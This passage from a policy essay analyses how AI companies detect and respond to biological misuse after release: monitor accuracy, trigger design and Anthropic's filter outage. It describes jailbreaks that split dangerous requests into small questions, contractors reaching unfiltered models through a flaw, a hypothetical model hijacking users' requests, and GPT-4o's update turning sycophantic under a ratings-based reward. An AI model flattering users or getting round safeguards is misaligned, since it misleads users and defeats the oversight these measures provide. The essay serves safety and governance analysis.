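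The system costs a fortieth as much to run as the comparison classifier and refuses 0.05% of live traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is a good result, but an attack that worked on seven of the eight would not count as a success by this standard.

### Whether a live event matches an earlier finding

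A label such as "high-risk dual use" is too broad to connect a flagged conversation with a particular test finding, because thousands of unrelated conversations could carry it. A reviewer needs to compare four things:

- **The route to harm:** who could do what with the help, and which obstacle it would remove.
- **The kind of help:** for example planning, design or troubleshooting.
- **The conditions:** the model version, its tools, the product and the length of the conversation.
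- **The failed safeguard:** refusal training, a filter, human review or an account check.

In the running example, the microbiologist showed that a novice could get help troubleshooting the growth of a dangerous pathogen over a long conversation, because refusal training often failed and the filters sometimes did too. If the flagged customer asked about a different pathogen and experiment, all four points would still match. The case would therefore be the known weakness, and the reviewer should send it to whoever is responsible for that finding.

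A partial match is also useful, because the difference shows who else needs to know. If the answer got through because a filter had crashed, engineers need to restore the filter, and retraining it won't help. If the same weakness also yields help with a chemical weapon, one repair may cover both, but the people who wrote the threat model should know that the problem is wider than they thought. If the customer's version of the model can search the web and the tested version couldn't, the failure rate measured before release no longer applies.

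Searching for similar wording would miss many events that share a cause. OpenAI sorted the 277 jailbreak reports from Gray Swan's platform into six groups. A search for the text of one report might not have found the others in its group, even if one fix would have dealt with them all. Wording can also match in otherwise different cases, as when a vetted vaccine researcher asks the microbiologist's question and OpenAI allows the answer. A text search is an easy way to find candidates, but it can't show whether two events have the same cause.

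Engineers can check a suspected match by replaying the live conversation on the current system. They need to replay it many times because the model's answers vary. Before release, the microbiologist's pattern got past all the safeguards in 6 of 300 attempts. If it now succeeds in 30 of 300, the problem is worse than the one the company accepted.

None of this works if the company has deleted the conversation. OpenAI has agreements with some business customers under which it screens the model's answers for dangerous biology but doesn't keep them. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary. The reason is that a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. But Anthropic's 2025 threat model assumes that a novice would need help for weeks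 or months, so the first stage of a project may be gone by the time somebody notices the last, unless the company keeps flagged conversations for longer.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless ones. Take the traffic assumed earlier, 2.5 billion messages a day of which 2,500 are dangerous, and a monitor that catches 95% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The share of its flags that are real is

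real flags ÷ all flags = (0.95 × 2,500) ÷ (0.95 × 2,500 + 0.001 × 2.5 billion)

which is just under 0.1%, or about one flag in 1,050. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, the company would have to employ about 26,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Now suppose that every flagged message goes to a second stage that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

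| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a day | 2,500 | about 2.5 billion |
| Flagged by the first stage | 2,375 | about 2.5 million |
| Flagged by both stages | about 2,256 | about 2,500 |

Nearly half the remaining flagged messages are dangerous, and 50 reviewers could handle them all. But a dangerous message now goes undetected if either stage misses it, so the number missed rises from 125 to about 244.

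In practice, the stages' mistakes are not independent, because the stages process the same text and their developers may have trained them on similar examples. The harmless messages that the first stage flags also come disproportionately from people such as vaccine researchers, whose questions resemble dangerous ones, so the second stage is more likely to flag them too. If the second stage wrongly flagged 10% of these harmless messages instead of 0.1%, about 250,000 false alarms would remain, and the company would need some 2,600 reviewers.

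Shared mistakes have one advantage here. The dangerous messages that the first stage catches are probably the more obvious ones, so the second stage should catch more than 95% of them. But when either of two safeguards can stop an answer alone, as with refusal training and a filter, shared mistakes only let more dangerous requests through. If each safeguard misses 5% of dangerous requests, 0.25% get past both when the misses are independent, compared with 5% when both miss the same requests.

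OpenAI's two tiers do different jobs, which avoids some of the overlap. But the reasoning model's precision of 64.7% would not hold in live traffic, where dangerous examples are far rarer than in a test set built around them. Suppose that 1% of messages, or 25 million a day, concern biology. To keep that precision while catching 83.8% of the 2,500 dangerous ones, the reasoning model could wrongly flag only about 1,100 harmless messages a day, fewer than one in 20,000. Most live biology messages are easier to clear than the borderline cases in the test, so the true error rate is surely lower than the test suggests, but the published results don't show by how much.

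At a refusal rate of 0.05%, like that of Anthropic's newer classifiers, a service handling 2.5 billion messages a day would refuse 1.25 million of them. If only 2,500 of the messages were dangerous, nearly all of those refusals would be mistaken. A company can tolerate that many automatic blocks because nobody has to read them, but people can review far fewer cases. Another Anthropic monitor looks for bad behaviour by AI models working inside the company, and rud.is reports that after automatic filtering it passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

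Counting flags by account is one way to use reviewers' time better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 50 messages has only about a one-in-50,000 chance of getting three or more flags, if the errors are independent. An attacker who sends 50 dangerous messages would get about 47. In the Gray Swan exercise, the system blocked attackers once every four messages on average, so persistent attackers do accumulate flags. But a working virologist accumulates them too, because whatever made the monitor misjudge her first question is likely to be present in her later ones. The count can help reviewers choose which accounts to examine, but someone still has to find out who the user is and what the work is for.

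### Eleven months without filters

All these calculations assume that the monitor is running. Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report, in August 2026, that its biological blocking filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no dangerous exchange could reach a reviewer.

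The gap opened in the month when Anthropic published its ASL-3 safeguards report, in which it promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models across different products and to test whether the safeguards worked consistently. Anthropic also said that an outage that let harmful answers through would be worse than a period in which attackers had a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a field, and that it expected such outages to be rare. But consistency tests can only find faults in products that are on the inventory, and the company's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

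Simply counting flags might have revealed the problem. At the newer classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags, or some 200 a day. The true figure could have been quite different, since the filters changed during the year and contractors are not ordinary customers, but it would not have been zero, particularly as some contractors' job was to attack the model. Anthropic could also send a few known red-team prompts through every platform each day and raise an alarm if any came back unblocked. This would cost almost nothing and keep old test findings useful even after engineers have fixed the weaknesses they revealed.

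After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had possible dual uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

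The 62 offer some reassurance. The red-teaming conversations offer less, because Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. Such a person's requests would look like ordinary work. There were about 378 of these conversations, few enough to read them all. If a random sample of 30 contains nothing worrying, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be worrying at the usual 95% confidence level.

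How reassuring the short conversations are depends on how people would use a model to make a weapon. Anthropic expects a novice to need sustained help. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is the bigger danger but thinks a single conversation could also give substantial uplift to someone with only one obstacle left. The ASL-3 report had similarly noted that a person might get a plan from the model quickly and carry it out alone over the following months. Nobody has good evidence about how people would use a model this way, so the short conversations are less reassuring than Anthropic's conclusion suggests.

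Anthropic now says that its models posed a low risk of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons in February 2026, up from the very low risk it reported at the time. It also wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this possibility is the right thing to worry about, and it matters more than the content of the 62 conversations. One forgotten setting disabled both the blocking and the record of what should have been blocked, which Anthropic had until then described as separate layers of protection.

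Anthropic learned of another failure on the contractor platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Claude Mythos Preview without biological blocking filters. To its credit, Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not detected the problem.

Partial monitoring can be nearly as bad as none when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's monitor for its internal AI models checks all traffic of some kinds and a small sample of others. rud.is points out that the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in traffic the monitor sampled at 0.2%. If ten incidents each consisted of a single exchange, sampling at that rate would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

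### What monitoring found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that investigators looking for biological misuse searched 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, so the figure is not a count of suspected weapons projects. It also does not show how common such research is among customers in general, because the search began with particular institutions.

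Anthropic described five cases in more detail, without naming the researchers or their countries. The cases illustrate fairly well what a filter can and can't do.

In one case, the filters blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every other exchange connected with it. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Anthropic still investigated, because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. It would have missed the platform if it had closed every case in which the safeguards had worked.

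In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited and mainly clerical help, for example with data analysis and study design. This is the best evidence in the report that the filters reduced a real user's access to dangerous help, but it relies on Anthropic's own judgement of how little the weaker models contributed.

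The filters did not stop the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The last two cases involved the computer design of venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and the filters allowed nearly everything. Anthropic says it designed them that way. They were meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were skilled scientists working on new molecules. The filters had the same limits as the threat model behind the tests, much as OpenAI's monitor would.

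Anthropic could not establish that anyone meant harm in any of the five cases, and it does not assert that they did. A conversation about the work may not reveal whether it is intended to cause harm, and the researchers themselves may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whose thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Open talk of killing people would be much easier to detect, but Anthropic notes that it usually comes from less sophisticated actors.

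A company can close an account without proving intent. Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. Bans are routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for all kinds of violation. But a banned user can come back. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case did so within days, and later arranged for other companies' more permissive models to handle the biology requests, so no single developer could have seen the whole project in its own traffic.

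Anthropic concludes from these cases that filters can't separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer it is through programmes for trusted users, backed by records of what those users do. The conclusion about filters seems right, since any rule that allowed the therapeutic work in the toxin cases would also allow its dangerous counterpart. Checking users' identity is an incomplete answer, because the people in all five cases were working scientists, some with credible institutions behind them. A check would have shown Anthropic who they were, which is valuable, but not what their employers intended to do with the results.

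### The cost of blocking too much

The obvious response to a missed case is to make the filter stricter, which Anthropic tried when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Passing blocked requests to Claude Opus 5 is less disruptive than refusing them, but the user still gets a weaker model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, June 2026) reported that the company had agreed to disclose when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Without such a notice, a doctor might mistake the weaker model's answer for the best one available.

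Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) gives an idea of how many people the filter affected. The company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Ordinary health questions, such as what a laboratory result means, now mostly stay with Fable 5, and clinicians get more help.

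By Anthropic's own revised standard, roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that the filter had been diverting no longer needed to be diverted. That is a heavy burden on patients, students and doctors. Anthropic defends the original filter by arguing that developing a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for the many customers with no interest in biology. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure, and the company did replace the filter fairly quickly.

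The announcement is less informative about safety. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how many such requests the old and new versions catch. An 85% fall in diverted requests would be excellent if the filter still caught everything it should, but worrying if it had begun to miss one dangerous request in ten. A company could check this by running the same red-team prompts through both versions, and could publish the percentage each one caught without revealing the prompts.

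Some over-blocking is deliberate. As a safety margin, the new filter diverts requests that are very likely harmless but closely resemble dangerous ones, and it still diverts professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1. Its verification programme offers scientists who need more access several Claude models with more permissive filters. Once Anthropic has approved a virologist, the monitor no longer flags many of her questions as dangerous, so preventing misuse depends heavily on whether the company approved the right person.

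## What should happen when a known risk appears after release

The reviewer who suspended the customer and closed the case needed a procedure that would lead him to the microbiologist's transcript and then to somebody with the authority to act on it.

Later proposals for such a procedure build on *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It adapts the way computer security teams respond to break-ins. A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer puts on a model already in use, from banning one user to withdrawing the model. The developer decides in advance what will trigger a correction and who may act. It then monitors live use, applies a correction when one is triggered, repairs the fault and works out why its tests missed the problem.

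*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, February 2024) asked NIST, the American standards agency, to recommend that developers keep response plans and thresholds for CBRN and other dangerous capabilities, and share the plans with government agencies. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) added that corrections depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging. In December 2024, an article in Tech Policy Press criticized the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release, according to the article. Companies have published more since then, but *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still describes the response to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

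### From detection to a new test

A complete procedure would have nine steps. OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of it.

| Step | What the company does | Who has published it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Learns of the event from a monitor, a user, an employee, a researcher or the press | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Match | Looks for an earlier test finding with the same cause | Neither, so this is a proposal |
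| Reproduce | Replays the conversation many times on the current system | OpenAI, as something its team may do |
| Grade severity | Judges how much harm the help could do and how easily others could get it | Both, without fixed levels |
| Contain | Applies a quick restriction to stop further harm | Both, in general terms |
| Notify | Tells the people responsible for the finding, the safeguard and the release | OpenAI, in general terms |
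| Reconsider the rating | Checks whether the reasons for releasing the model still hold | Both, in part |
| Repair | Fixes the cause and tests the fix | Both |
| Add to the test set | Runs the same attack against every later model | OpenAI, as something its team may do |

The company should first save the conversation, the model version and the filter settings, because engineers may change the system within hours and make the event impossible to reproduce. In a severe case, it should then contain the problem without waiting to match the event to a known risk or reproduce it.

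OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "rapid remediation protocol" in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. The remediation team receives reports from social media, live traffic and a bug bounty that rewards outsiders for finding biological jailbreaks. OpenAI says the team may check that an attack is reproducible, confirm that the automated systems missed it, patch those systems, update the safety tests and decide whether the model needs retraining. The team also routinely reviews all the vulnerabilities and fixes.

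The protocol covers most of the engineering but has no deadline. The team also establishes only that the live systems missed the attack, not whether testers had already found it. If the testers missed it too, the company needs better tests. If they had found it and the company had accepted the risk, the people who approved the release need to know that it has now happened.

OpenAI's later framework for Californian and European law outlines a broader AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under this plan, staff decide whether an event counts as an incident, grade its severity, notify the right teams, and investigate its cause and scope. They also write a retrospective "if needed". The outline contains no severity levels or time limits.

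In its ASL-3 safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months. Anthropic chooses its response based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the fix would cost and how much it would disrupt legitimate users.

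In Anthropic's test, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. A known attack still works until the new classifier is deployed, so the company needs a cruder restriction that it can switch on immediately.

Anthropic's public commitment to have such restrictions ready has weakened. In May 2025, Anthropic promised to develop internal procedures for incidents, including restricting access in emergencies, and to run exercises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored this promise at 50%, partly because it concerned future procedures rather than existing ones. The governance commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer include it. Anthropic may well have the procedures, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that promise.

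### A record that connects the two stages

Matching is the step that would have helped the reviewer most, and it requires a record that the testers write before release. This is what the invented company could have written about the microbiologist's finding:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen when the user splits the request into many small troubleshooting questions |
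| Route to harm | A novice gets past laboratory failures that would otherwise stop him |
| Test conditions | Customer version, one long conversation, no web search. Useful help in 45 of 300 conversations without the filters and 6 of 300 with them |
| Safeguard relied on | The blocking filters |
| Expected live rate | 0.1 harmful answers a month, counting each conversation once |
| Trigger | For partial help: one case, replay it; two in a month, take the first action; three in a month, review the release decision. For complete, usable help: one case is enough for all three |
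| Responsible person | The head of biological safeguards, or the deputy on call |
| First action | Hold back answers in long biology conversations until the slower monitor has checked them |
| Deadline | First action within an hour, replay within a day, review within a week |

The entry describes the behaviour in words a reviewer would search for. The method belongs in a restricted file, because anyone who stole a searchable list of working jailbreaks could use them.

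The expected live rate is the hardest field to fill in. Here the filters failed in 2% of the test conversations, and the company guessed from earlier traffic that about five customers a month would try something similar. That gives 0.1 harmful answers a month. Both numbers are rough, but a company that accepts a risk has assumed some rate, and writing it down lets somebody check it later.

Companies have come close to this. OpenAI promised to record what would undermine its reasons for accepting a risk, and Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show its safeguards were keeping risk within the accepted range. The ASL-3 report responds to that requirement mostly with a list of things to watch, but it includes one checkable prediction, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in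 every five to ten.

That prediction also limits how long Anthropic can take to fix jailbreaks. If each one works for ten days before engineers fix it, a new one every 50 to 100 days uses up the whole allowance. If engineers fix each one within a day, the company can tolerate a new one every five to ten days. Anthropic says it would consider burdensome remedies if jailbreaks turn out to be far more common than expected, which is reasonable but leaves the decision for later.

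### How many events are too many

Suppose that the release case, meaning the company's recorded reasons for releasing the model, allows for 0.1 harmful answers a month, and reviewers confirm three in one month. A Poisson model gives the probability of a number of rare, independent events when only their average rate is known. For an average of λ events a month, the chance of exactly k is e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!. The chance of three or more is therefore one minus the chances of none, one and two:

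1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.000155

If the estimate were right, this would happen in about one month out of 6,500. A wrong estimate is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. The people who approved the release relied on the estimate, so they should review their decision even if no harm followed.

The review should find out whether the company misjudged how many people would try the method or how often the filters would stop them. If 150 customers tried it and three succeeded, the filters are working as they did in testing, but far more people are trying than the company expected. If only five tried and three succeeded, the filters are failing. Engineers can fix the filters, but investigators should look into a sudden interest in growing pathogens.

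The calculation can mislead in several ways. Three harmful answers to one persistent user aren't independent, so the company should count them as one event. If the number of users has tripled since release, the expected rate rises to 0.3 a month and the chance of three or more is about one in 280, still small but much less surprising. The expected rate must also cover only the harmful answers that reviewers will find. If the monitor misses half of them, three confirmed answers suggest a total of about six.

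A company with many findings also has to consider how often its triggers would fire by chance. The table assumes 200 findings, each with an expected rate of 0.1 a month. The last two columns are for a finding whose true rate is ten times what the company expected.

| Harmful answers in a month | Times a year the trigger fires across 200 findings if every estimate is right | Chance of firing each month if the true rate is ten times higher | Average wait |
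|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | 228 | 63% | under 2 months |
| Two or more | 11 | 26% | about 4 months |
| Three or more | 0.4 | 8% | about a year |

A trigger set at three events almost never gives a false alarm, but on its own it would leave a tenfold error undiscovered for about a year. A trigger set at one event catches the error quickly but fires four or five times a week, which is too often to call a meeting with the chief executive each time but acceptable for an automatic replay. The entry for the microbiologist's finding therefore has different actions for one, two and three events.

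### When one event is enough

The reviewer saw only one harmful conversation, seven weeks after release. If the company's estimate of 0.1 a month is right, the chance of at least one by then is about 15%, so the count gives the company little reason to doubt the estimate.

But the count doesn't measure how serious each event was. If the customer received complete, usable help with a step he could not have completed alone, waiting for two more cases means letting two more people get the same kind of help. And if the company accepted the risk at release because it believed that anything getting past the filters would be vague or incomplete, a single complete answer proves that belief wrong.

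O'Brien and colleagues give an example of a trigger that a single case can set off. If there is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or using the same abilities to design a harmless agent, the company calls an emergency meeting. Only safety-critical customers keep access to the model, and everyone else returns to the previous generation until the company has closed the safety gap or removed the ability. Companies also need to revise old triggers, since many biologists now use AI for design work and the harmless-agent condition would probably be met far too often.

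Drug trials have a useful rule for such cases. When a participant falls ill, nobody knows at first whether the drug caused the illness. The researcher running the trial reports it to the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. If the company or the board finds the illness worrying, the trial pauses. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review that recommendation. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused COVID-19 trials in this way.

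An AI company could copy parts of this process by pausing before the cause is known and letting somebody outside the business order the pause. It can't copy the whole process. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials, and a delay like that would be very hard on the customers of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Someone also needs the authority to act at night, when senior leaders may be unavailable. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team shuts the model down, as a written playbook allows. O'Brien and colleagues also describe Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker could pull to stop the production line. A reviewer with similar power could block one narrow topic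 for a day, which would be easy to reverse if it proved to be a mistake.

### What the company can do, and what it costs

| Action | When it helps | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a user | One person is the problem | The user may return, and the method still works for others |
| Tighten a filter | The attack follows a recognisable pattern | Blocks legitimate scientists, and may take days to install |
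| Limit a feature | The attack depends on it | Breaks products and habits that rely on the feature |
| Restrict access | The company can't identify the attackers or stop the method | Most customers lose the model |
| Roll back | The problem arrived with a new version | Customers lose the improvements, and old faults return |
| Withdraw | The danger is severe and nothing else works | Customers' products fail, and some customers leave for good |

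The company can combine these actions, and should usually start with the least disruptive one that would work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the same principle to hostile AI systems that have escaped human control. It prescribes closer monitoring and isolation of the affected system for the lowest class of incident, and shutting down networks and cutting off computing power for the next.

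For the microbiologist's attack, limiting a feature looks promising because the method depends on a long conversation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reducing how much text the model can process at once, or resetting a session after a certain number of prompts. An attacker could get around either limit by keeping notes and starting again, but would lose time and might set off more flags. The limits would also hinder everyone else with a long document or project, so the company should apply them only to conversations about biology.

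Banning an account is easy, but the attacker then knows that the company has noticed. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who he is and what he wants. A company can't do that while its model is helping a user with a pathogen, but it could block the dangerous answers, leave the account open and let investigators read the history.

If the customer has already passed the instructions on to other people, the company can no longer contain that incident, though a restriction may still stop the next customer. Repairing the problem, rather than containing it, means changing the model or the filter so that the method stops working. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI rolled back the new version and changed the standing instructions of the version that stayed in use. It later noted that such instructions are easy to change but affect a model's behaviour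 less than further training does.

A rollback helps only if the older model is safer. The microbiologist's method might work just as well on the previous version, so engineers should test it there before moving millions of people back to that version. They should also check which of the older model's known weaknesses would return.

Withdrawal was easier when fewer businesses depended on these models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to rely on it. A company that withdraws a major model today may break software in hospitals or emergency services, which could cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want these customers to have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.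 They also want contracts to allow for emergency withdrawals. Otherwise a company that has guaranteed its service will be available could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

Before restoring full service, the company has to show that the repair works. If engineers train and test a filter on the same customer conversation, they learn only that it recognises that conversation. They should train it on some variations of the attack and test it on others. If 300 new variations all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the attack's success rate. With five attempts a month, that is at most about one harmful answer every 20 months on average, which the company can enter as the new expected rate. The company then adds the variations to its permanent test set.

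People who didn't build the repair should test it as well. Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The two teams met roughly once a week, according to OpenAI. This testing happened before release, but the same arrangement would suit a repair to a live system, particularly when the outside testers found the original weakness.

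Almost none of this is possible once a developer has released a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's filters. The developer can stop distributing the model and warn people, but it can't recall the copies. Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues consider this worthwhile because most large-scale use takes place on those companies' computers, but an attacker with suitable hardware wouldn't need them. A developer planning to publish weights should therefore accept only risks it would be willing to leave in the world permanently.

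### Whether to fix the triggers in advance

A fixed trigger can fire when nothing is wrong. Reviewers who see too many false alarms begin to ignore real ones, and a company that withdraws a model unnecessarily harms its customers and itself. O'Brien and colleagues propose graded responses, with a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering some answers and a high threshold for shutting the model down. The arithmetic supports this approach. With 200 findings and a trigger of two events a month, the company would tighten a filter unnecessarily about 11 times a year, which is a nuisance but not a serious harm.

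The effect on the testers is harder to deal with. If recording a finding means setting a deadline, making someone responsible and perhaps delaying the release, a busy team has good reason to call the finding a curiosity and leave it out. Or the team might record it but set the expected rate so high that the observed rate never reaches the trigger.

To partly remedy inflated rates, the company should use the same number for the trigger and the release decision. A team that enters five harmful answers a month to avoid false alarms must then persuade the chief executive to accept that rate, while entering a very low number to get the model approved will soon set off the trigger.

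Omissions from the register are harder to prevent. The company could have red teamers file their reports directly in the register, bypassing the team that wants to release the model, and have an auditor compare the register with the outside testers' own notes. A safe way for staff to complain would also help. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and updates its board on the reports every quarter. But a missing finding would count as a breach only if the policy required staff to record it.

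Anthropic also objects on principle to fixing tests and controls in advance. When it dropped its preset tests in 2024, it argued that such tests can miss new risks or be too cautious about old ones, and it now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". The objection is fair for dangers that nobody has seen yet. It applies less to the microbiologist's attack, because the company already knows what the attack looks like, how often it worked and which safeguard was supposed to stop it.

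The argument for deciding in advance is that the decision gets harder after release. Beforehand, nobody knows which finding will reappear, and no customers depend on the model yet. Once the model is out, a restriction may reduce sales, damage the company's reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, while rivals with the same weakness carry on. People reviewing the first few harmful answers will therefore have plenty of reasons to wait for another before acting.

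A company can abandon a safety commitment it made in advance. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first scaling policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped it in the February 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that this broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle.

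That history is a reason to distrust any rule that a company can rewrite alone, but it is weaker evidence against a trigger tied to one finding. Anthropic had promised to stop its main work based on a threshold it found very hard to measure. Holding back some biology answers for a few days is far less disruptive, and reviewers can count harmful answers fairly easily. OpenAI has accepted a more disruptive internal trigger, its 30-minute rule for training runs. In the summer of 2026, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. No customer lost access in either case, so these examples don't show how a company would behave if it had to restrict a popular product.

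The sensible compromise is to set the early steps in advance and leave the later ones to judgement. When a trigger fires, the company should have to investigate and apply a temporary restriction. Experts should then decide whether to roll back or withdraw the model. An executive who overrides a trigger should have to write down why. Once a trigger has fired, nobody responsible for the model's sales should be able to raise the threshold.

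## Three cases where a problem known inside a company reached the public

In all three cases, people at OpenAI had noticed warning signs before the public learned of the problem. The quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI described the first case itself, in a fairly candid review. The evidence for the second comes mostly from newspaper reports citing unnamed sources. For the third, OpenAI published a detailed technical report, but outside researchers and journalists uncovered a related incident that the company had not disclosed.

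### GPT-4o's sycophantic update, April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, fed their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation.

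On May 2, OpenAI published a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes what the company knew before the release. Some expert testers, whose job includes long conversations with each new model, had said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the testers' unease, and it now says this was the wrong call.

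The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also used such ratings as one of its measures. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them, so the test could hardly have exposed the problem.

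OpenAI's standard release tests couldn't expose the sycophancy either, because none of them measured it. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and researchers elsewhere in the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress.

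The warning reached the people who made the decision, and they overruled it. This was less careless than it seems in hindsight, because a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off to somebody would release very few. But OpenAI could easily have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to turn their impression into a test. For example, they could have written 50 messages to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, then compared the old and new versions' replies.

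OpenAI changed its release rules afterwards. Problems with deception, reliability or personality, among others, can now block a release, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

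The software developer Willison (2025) called the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a technical failure. The second explanation is still the company's own account. The review does not give the number of uneasy testers or quote what they wrote, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

### GPT-5 and questions about poisons and biological weapons

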